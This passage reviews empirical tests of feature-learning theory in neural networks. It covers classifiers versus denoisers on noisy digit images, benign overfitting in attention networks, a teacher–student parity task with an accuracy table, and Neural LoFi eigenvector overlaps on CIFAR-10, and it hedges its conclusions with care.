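Ordinary photographs have no known signal vector, so Han and colleagues built a data set from 50 images each of the handwritten digits 0 and 1. They dimmed each image to a tenth of its brightness and placed a patch of random noise of the same size next to it. For each training example, they measured the largest correlation any neuron had with the digit and the largest any neuron had with the noise patch, then averaged each measure over the 100 examples.

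At the end of training, the classifier's noise correlations were much larger than its digit correlations, while the denoising network's were closer in size. When the digits kept half their brightness, the classifier learned mainly the digits, while the denoising network still learned both. This matches the theory's prediction about which patterns each objective favours. Unlike in the patch model, images of the same digit are similar but not identical. Two brightness levels are too few to show where the classifier switches from noise to signal, or whether the switch depends on n·SNR².

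Jiang and colleagues trained a larger network, with two attention layers of four parallel units each, on digit images whose borders they had replaced with noise. They varied the number of training images from 3,000 to 8,400 and the SNR from 0.2 to 2. As either increased, test loss fell and overfitting went from harmful to benign. Most theories of learning predict that more data and a clearer signal help, so this trend is weaker evidence for the formula than the close fit on synthetic data.

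Oh and colleagues tested a less obvious prediction, that the student's gain over its teacher first rises and then falls as the amount of data grows. They dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to 2 per cent of their brightness to make them hard signals, and replaced the borders with noise. Each input was a pair of digits, either both even or both odd, and the label was their parity. The teacher was a small fully connected network, and the student was a network with three convolutional layers.

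| Examples the teacher labelled | Teacher accuracy, % | Student accuracy, % | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.06 | 84.62 | −1.4 |
| 1,000 | 85.93 | 88.34 | 2.4 |
| 1,500 | 86.42 | 88.46 | 2.0 |
| 2,000 | 86.69 | 87.44 | 0.8 |
| 2,500 | 85.86 | 86.55 | 0.7 |

The averages follow the predicted pattern. But each comes from five runs, and the student's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 4.0 points across runs. The gain at 1,000 examples is several times its standard error, but the later decline could be partly due to chance.

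Tests on unaltered photographs usually don't measure a neuron's correlation with a known direction. For example, the average gradient outer product describes a whole layer, and the ensemble and label-noise experiments on CIFAR-10 measured accuracy. Dandi and colleagues came closer to tracking individual directions. They trained a four-layer network to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 and compared the eight main directions of each layer's weights with the features that Neural LoFi selects for that layer. They applied both sets of directions to 10,000 new images and measured how closely the two resulting sets of functions matched.

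When the layers trained one at a time, the overlap rose in steps. Each layer moved towards its predicted features while it trained, then stayed roughly stable. When all the layers trained together, as they do in practice, the steps disappeared. The theory's layer-by-layer order therefore depends at least partly on the training procedure it assumes.

Neural LoFi's accuracy shows a similar limit. With few examples, or early in training, it matched or beat networks trained by gradient descent. With more data and longer training, those networks did better, so they evidently learned something that the second-order correlations don't capture.

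Dandi and colleagues also tested their condition for when features emerge. They computed the eigenvectors of Ĉ from subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes and compared them with those from 60,000 images. In more than one layer, the overlap for individual eigenvectors rose sharply near the predicted sample sizes. This threshold is quantitative and appears in real photographs without added noise, but it applies to eigenvectors that Neural LoFi computes, not to the neurons of a network trained by gradient descent.
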